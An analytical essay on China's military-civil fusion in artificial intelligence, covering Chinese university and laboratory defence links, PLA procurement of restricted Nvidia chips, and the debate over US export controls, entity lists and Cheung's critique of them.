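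East China Normal University shows why it is hard to judge a university by its reputation. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that rates Chinese universities by their defence and security links, had rated it "low risk". Of the 51 universities with at least two AI contracts, the institute rated 29 as high or very high risk and 14 as medium or low. It had not rated the other eight.

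A laboratory's English name can also mislead. California Insider's *Chinese Defense Labs Exploit Nearly $1 Billion in US Research Funds* reports on a study of 45 laboratories that Beijing recognises as defence laboratories. Almost all had dropped "defence" from their official English names. One of them, a powder metallurgy laboratory, is at Central South University in Changsha.

Universities may also help the military obtain hardware. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, examined Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. It found that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted American-designed AI chips for about US$1.7 million. C4ADS concludes that they used their academic status to justify the imports and obscured their ties to military and intelligence bodies. Fifty-six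 chips is a small number for AI research, but the count is a minimum because buyers often include the chips in large orders for many products.

Cheung observes that most careers stay inside one bureaucratic system, which would limit how much knowledge moves between universities, companies and the arms industry. There are exceptions. NTD, an outlet hostile to the Chinese government, reports in *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs* that a senior CETC scientist has run Shanghai Jiao Tong's AI institute since 2020. Tengden's founder also moved out of one of the conglomerates. Two cases are too few to disprove a claim about most careers, but they show how one well-placed person can connect the arms industry with a university or company.

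### Compulsion and incentives

Firms that win contracts by bidding are selling voluntarily, but American officials have often described cooperation with the military as compulsory. In January 2020 Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, said that Chinese law required companies and researchers to share technology with the military.

CNAS found no law that orders companies to hand anything over to the military. The Party's charter mentions fusion, but it binds only Party members and contains no such order. China's parliament was considering a law on fusion by 2012 and had a draft in 2018, but Kania reported in 2023 that the effort seemed to have stalled. The 2015 National Security Law requires companies and citizens to protect national security. It does not explicitly require them to help with weapons research, but its wording is vague enough for officials to stretch it that far.

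The lack of a specific law gives a company limited protection, because the Party can apply pressure without one. Kania accepts that officials could force a company to transfer technology to the PLA, but doubts that they could do so systematically. She finds that policy has relied mainly on incentives and reform. The 2021 CNAS paper explains that a modern weapon can have tens of thousands of components from thousands of suppliers, so although officials might seize one invention, they cannot order that many firms to keep inventing and cooperating.

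Firms can also resist quietly. When the internet regulator asked for user data, the ride-hailing company Didi handed over paper printouts, which were much harder to use. Tencent and Alibaba at first refused to give the central bank data for a credit-scoring scheme. Both episodes happened before 2021, and neither involved the armed forces, which might be harder to refuse. CNAS adds that Party committees inside companies and conditions on state finance were increasing the government's leverage.

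Kania and Laskai make this argument, not Cheung, but it fits his account with Hagt, in which the main obstacle is that conglomerates keep willing firms out. The contract notices also support it, since 3,789 organisations bid for the PLA's AI work in two years. They are better evidence that voluntary supply is common than that compulsion is rare, because a forced transfer would never appear in a public tender. Kania's argument also concerns the system as a whole, so it is less reassuring to a foreign company worried about one valuable technology held by a Chinese partner. A single technology is what coercion could most easily obtain.

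## The argument over US restrictions

Pompeo's claim about compulsory cooperation was part of a wider American case against fusion. The U.S. State Department's 2020 statement *What is Military-Civil Fusion (MCF)?* describes fusion as a Communist Party strategy to build the most technologically advanced military in the world. The department says the Party believes that AI will drive the next revolution in warfare and that the first country to apply it will dominate.

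Cheung would accept most of that. The dispute is mainly over the department's claims about foreign involvement. The department says China supports fusion with other countries' technology, which it obtains through investment, joint research, recruitment of scientists, forced transfer, espionage and theft. It cites the China Scholarship Council, which requires the scholars it funds to report on their overseas research to Chinese diplomats. Foreign universities and companies may therefore be helping to build Chinese weapons "often without their knowledge or consent". If so, an exporter cannot rely on a Chinese customer's promise of peaceful use, and there is a case for restricting whole classes of customers without waiting for proof of misuse. The department does not estimate how often such misuse happens.

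### The measures and where they stand

Exporters need a licence from the US Commerce Department to send controlled American goods or technology to foreign organisations on its Entity List, and for many items officials start from a presumption of refusal. Listings have no expiry date, although a company can apply for removal. In December 2020 the department listed Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest chipmaker, citing military-civil fusion and accusing the company of "supporting China's military modernization efforts". Emily Weinstein, then a researcher at CSET, discussed the case in a 2021 exchange on the website ChinaFile, to which Kania and Cheung also contributed.

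The Cipher Brief's *To Beat China, America Must Balance AI Innovation with National Security* describes one round of additions to the list as part of a series of efforts to thwart fusion. The round included the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the department accused of developing AI models and chips for military use. In September 2025 the department added 23 more Chinese organisations, two of them for allegedly acquiring American chipmaking equipment for SMIC.

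A listed company could also buy through a subsidiary that was not on the list. The affiliates rule of September 2025 closed that route by applying the licence requirement to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed organisations. The Commerce Department suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, after it had been in force for about six weeks, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

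Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China will also keep its export controls on 16 American organisations suspended for two more months from 10 November, to carry out what the two sides agreed in trade talks. The matching dates suggest that Washington is trading the affiliates rule for Chinese concessions, so the rule's return may depend more on those talks than on the progress of military-civil fusion.

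Other controls apply to products. From 2022 the Commerce Department by default refused licences to sell high-end AI chips to China. The law firm summary *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) explains that since January 2026 officials have considered applications case by case if the chip is below new performance thresholds and already on sale in the United States.

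In November 2026 the department tightened the rules elsewhere. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips in data centres anywhere that provide significant computing power to companies based in China. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because officials fear that buyers there will pass the chips on.

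The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies instead restricts what the American military buys. It includes 188 firms, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). Being listed brings no direct sanctions, according to *China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban* (2026), but from 2027 the restrictions should also cover listed companies' products that the Pentagon buys through other suppliers.

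Alibaba sued the Pentagon in June 2026 for putting it on a blacklist of companies with alleged ties to China's military. It argued that its business is commercial and that the Pentagon had no evidence of military ties (Dang 2026, *Alibaba sues Pentagon over China military blacklist*). In October a federal judge ruled that the government could not deny companies Pentagon contracts merely because their lobbyists also worked for Alibaba, but the ruling left Alibaba on the list. The Pentagon may be right about some firms and wrong about others. Baidu, at least, had a joint laboratory with CETC, a state-owned defense electronics company.

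In November 2020 President Trump barred Americans from investing in companies that the Pentagon had identified as Chinese military companies. The Biden administration moved the ban to a separate Treasury list in 2021. Cheung and Hagt found that the conglomerates were using the stock market to pay for their expansion, so the ban fits their findings better than most of the other measures do.

A presidential proclamation of May 2020 made ties to organisations involved in fusion a ground for refusing or revoking the visas of Chinese graduate students and researchers. The proclamation has no expiry date. But a university's involvement in fusion is weak evidence about any individual student.

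### Cheung's objections

Cheung thinks American officials have greatly exaggerated fusion. In *Innovate to Dominate*, as quoted by The China Project, he writes that fusion "has conveniently emerged to represent all that is evil and threatening" about the Chinese party-state. For example, Weinstein recalled in the ChinaFile exchange that the Commerce Department had attributed its 2020 ban on TikTok to the company's "active" part in fusion, although the legal grounds were data collection and privacy. The department later removed the announcement.

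In *Book Talk*, an interview about the book, Cheung (2022) warned against treating China as a "techno-security monster". He estimated that the whole techno-security state, including dual-use industries such as shipbuilding and aviation, made up less than 10 per cent of GDP, and said that the rest of the economy posed no threat to the outside world. That last claim is too strong, because an ordinary trading company outside the techno-security state can still buy a restricted chip and sell it to the PLA.

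Cheung compares the scale of the US response to using "a sledgehammer to fix an errant nail". In The China Project's account, the sledgehammer is America's massive export controls and its disengagement from China. Cheung is less critical of the lists of restricted organisations, which he calls "a useful but reactive and limited defense". Chinese organisations hide their identities and find new routes to foreign technology, so the lists always lag behind the current buyers. The affiliates rule addressed this weakness, so its suspension is awkward for anyone who wants controls to be both narrow and effective.

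Cheung also points out that the commercial and defence sectors are far more integrated in the United States than in China. His 2022 brief calls American integration "mature" and China's "early-stage". American public money supports research centres and consortia that join companies, universities and government agencies, and the state attracts private firms with incentives such as cost sharing. So fusion is hardly sinister in itself, and Americans who condemn it in principle can be accused of hypocrisy. But the comparison is a weak argument against controls, because if these links helped make the American military strong, Washington has a reason to slow a rival trying to build them too.

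The last objection is that American pressure drove the programme out of sight. According to The China Project, that pressure led Beijing to conceal its work on military-civil fusion from 2019. The censorship made fusion harder to study, but much information remained available, including the contract notices that McFaul and colleagues used. It probably hindered outsiders trying to follow the policy's aims and organisation more than those tracking purchases.

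### From "bold action" to the sledgehammer

Cheung had taken a different tone in a January 2020 report with Hagt. They described the tools available to the US government as "limited" and ended by suggesting that "bold action may be the only means" of protecting America's military lead.

Cheung and Hagt were mostly concerned with investment. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which can block foreign purchases of American companies, had recently gained power over some minority stakes, but Congress had dropped a plan to review American investment going to China. They saw a deeper difficulty with technologies such as machine tools, biotechnology and AI, which have huge commercial markets and reach weapons only through long supply chains, so officials can hardly tell which sales matter. They doubted that American politics could produce the will for a comprehensive response.

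Timing partly explains the change of tone. The visa proclamation, the investment ban and the SMIC listing all came after the 2020 report, so "limited" and "sledgehammer" describe American policy at different stages. The 2020 report also did not specify what bold action should consist of. Sponsorship does not explain the change, because the US Department of Defense also funded the research behind the 2022 book.

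Cheung still supported some pressure on China. In the 2022 brief, an excerpt from the same book, he says that the United States must improve its own system and "find ways to undermine the Chinese effort". He expects access to foreign technology to remain essential to China for a long time. He writes that separating the two economies would hurt both countries in ordinary commerce but would hurt China far more in security technology. The two positions are consistent if he wants pressure on security technology and objects to measures that reach well beyond it.

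In 2020 Cheung and Hagt argued that dual-use technology was spread so widely through supply chains that nobody could monitor it properly. If they were right, this favours broad controls, because a narrow list would miss most of what matters. That is a difficulty for Cheung's criticism of broad restrictions, which assumes that officials can identify the technologies to target.

In the ChinaFile exchange, Cheung wrote that research on fusion was too thin and too close to the official Chinese line to guide policy, and that the wider study of civil-military integration had stagnated since the 1990s. He wanted better ways to measure how much integration was actually happening, in China and elsewhere, and warned that Washington might otherwise be "caught by surprise". This is sensible long-term advice, but officials deciding licence applications cannot wait for better measures. Until those exist,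 Cheung's own judgement that fusion is modest also rests on incomplete evidence.

Much of his other advice concerns problems in the United States itself, which would be worth fixing whatever happens to military-civil fusion. The 2022 brief criticises American defence procurement as rigid and averse to risk. The Pentagon deals mainly with contractors it already trusts and misses much of the most inventive commercial work. American rules also hinder technology sharing with close allies such as Canada, Britain and Australia.

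### Does modest fusion make a transfer safe?

Cheung's case for restraint depends on his finding that fusion has not got far. But that finding describes an average, whereas an exporter deals with a particular customer. The expected harm from a sale is roughly:

chance that the military uses the technology × damage if it does

Very few Chinese firms do defence work, so one picked at random would almost certainly have no military customer. But buyers of advanced AI chips are not a random sample of Chinese firms. When the buyer is a defence conglomerate such as CETC, military use is likely even if military-civil fusion has failed everywhere else.

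Cheung and Hagt's own work strengthens this objection, since they thought military modernisation might continue without much commercial participation. A conglomerate can use an imported machine or chip directly. Weak fusion might even make imports more valuable, since a conglomerate that does not get a technology from private Chinese firms has more reason to look abroad for it.

The same reasoning supports Cheung's case against the broadest measures. If few people or companies in a group have military links, a rule that covers the whole group mostly stops harmless exchanges, and the United States loses any benefit from them. His evidence is therefore a good reason not to treat every Chinese student or company as a suspect, though it does little to justify approving any particular sale.

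The argument from modesty is also weaker if fusion improves, because know-how that reaches China today will still be there. In 2022 Cheung himself was optimistic that fusion would improve. Kania has criticised American exaggeration as sharply as Cheung, but she told Congress's commission in 2023 that fusion was a "consequential component" of China's plan to overtake the United States. She expected it to matter most in areas such as space, robotics and AI, where the American lead is least secure. Fusion could succeed in those fields while the national average stayed low for years.

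Peter Wood, another contributor to the ChinaFile exchange, also warned against taking fusion too lightly, but for a different reason. He argued that it is mainly an internal programme to make China's manufacturing, transport, education and research work better together, not just a scheme for acquiring foreign technology. On this view, export controls cannot defeat fusion, however strict they are. Wood still wanted tighter controls on technology transfer, along with more American investment in infrastructure, education and research.

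### The case for narrower measures

In the same exchange, Kania and Laskai wrote that intellectual property theft and illicit technology transfer, which harm the United States, are often linked to fusion but are "hardly synonymous" with it. They argued that Washington could act against such theft and transfer through better cybersecurity, research safeguards and prosecutions, but that complaining about fusion itself would not change Chinese policy.

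They also proposed appealing to Chinese companies' interest in profits and foreign customers. A company that disclosed its business and stayed out of military work would get better access to the American market. Treating all Chinese firms as accomplices removes that incentive, because a firm that expects to be blacklisted anyway loses little by selling to the PLA.

The plan depends on telling the two kinds of company apart, which is hard when firms conceal their defence work. Even a company that makes an honest declaration might be unable to keep to it if the Party later presses it to cooperate. The plan is therefore better suited to goods whose later use the seller can check, such as machines that need regular servicing, than to designs or know-how that a buyer can copy.

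Weinstein's advice was more modest. She wanted officials to invoke fusion only in "the most discrete and targeted way", and she wanted government agencies to share what they know to avoid more mistakes like the one over TikTok. Anja Manuel and Leo Carter supported narrowly drawn controls on critical dual-use technology, and wanted American universities to keep admitting foreign researchers, with some safeguards. None of the contributors called for an end to controls.

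### What the controls have done

AI chips provide the best evidence, because the PLA names the chip models it wants in public tenders. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records for WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese businesses. Restricted Nvidia chips kept appearing in the records after each round of controls. He traced a network of 374 companies and institutions, including military units, defence universities, shell companies and commercial middlemen. Some suppliers hid American chips inside servers they sold as Chinese, and some military buyers rented computing power instead of buying the chips.

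The controls had an effect. WireScreen reports failed tenders and shortages, and Costello concludes that the controls "raised the cost of acquisition at every stage". He also thinks the workarounds are a useful source of intelligence because they reveal who supplies the PLA and how. This partly answers Cheung's complaint about concealment, at least for buyers who still have to publish tenders.

The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* reports that military units and academies requested specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and that nearly half of these requests were for Nvidia's A100 and A800. Some of the requests broke no American rule, because the United States began to restrict the A100 only in 2022 and Nvidia sold the A800 legally in China until late 2023. A request also does not prove that the chips were delivered. The records cannot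 show how much the controls slowed the PLA down, because it is unknown how many chips it would have bought without them.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. C4ADS (2026) used Chinese government records, company data and Southeast Asian trade data to identify three routes by which restricted chips probably reach Chinese users, including direct purchase by universities and research institutes. It describes China's ability to get the chips as "sustained and adaptive".

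These findings support Cheung's description of the lists as useful but limited, but they do not settle whether Washington should loosen its controls or enforce them better. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* concludes from PLA procurement documents that Washington should enforce them better. In one document, the PLA requests a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek for use with propaganda and "psychological attack" systems. American export rules cannot withhold a commercial Chinese model, but they can reduce the supply of the computing power needed to run it on a large scale.

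Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, also objects to the easing of chip controls. Bresnick, who co-wrote the CSET contract study, argues that the Trump administration was frightened by China's restrictions on rare earths, and that it may be giving up a lasting technological advantage for a short period of calm. His criticism is almost the reverse of Cheung's in 2022, but American policy had changed a good deal in between. By late 2026 Washington had suspended the affiliates rule and was considering chip sales it would once have refused, while tightening control over chips in other countries. The sledgehammer metaphor no longer fits this mixture very well. The rule on remote computing took effect only on 19 November, too recently for Chinese procurement records to show whether it has made renting computing power harder for the PLA.
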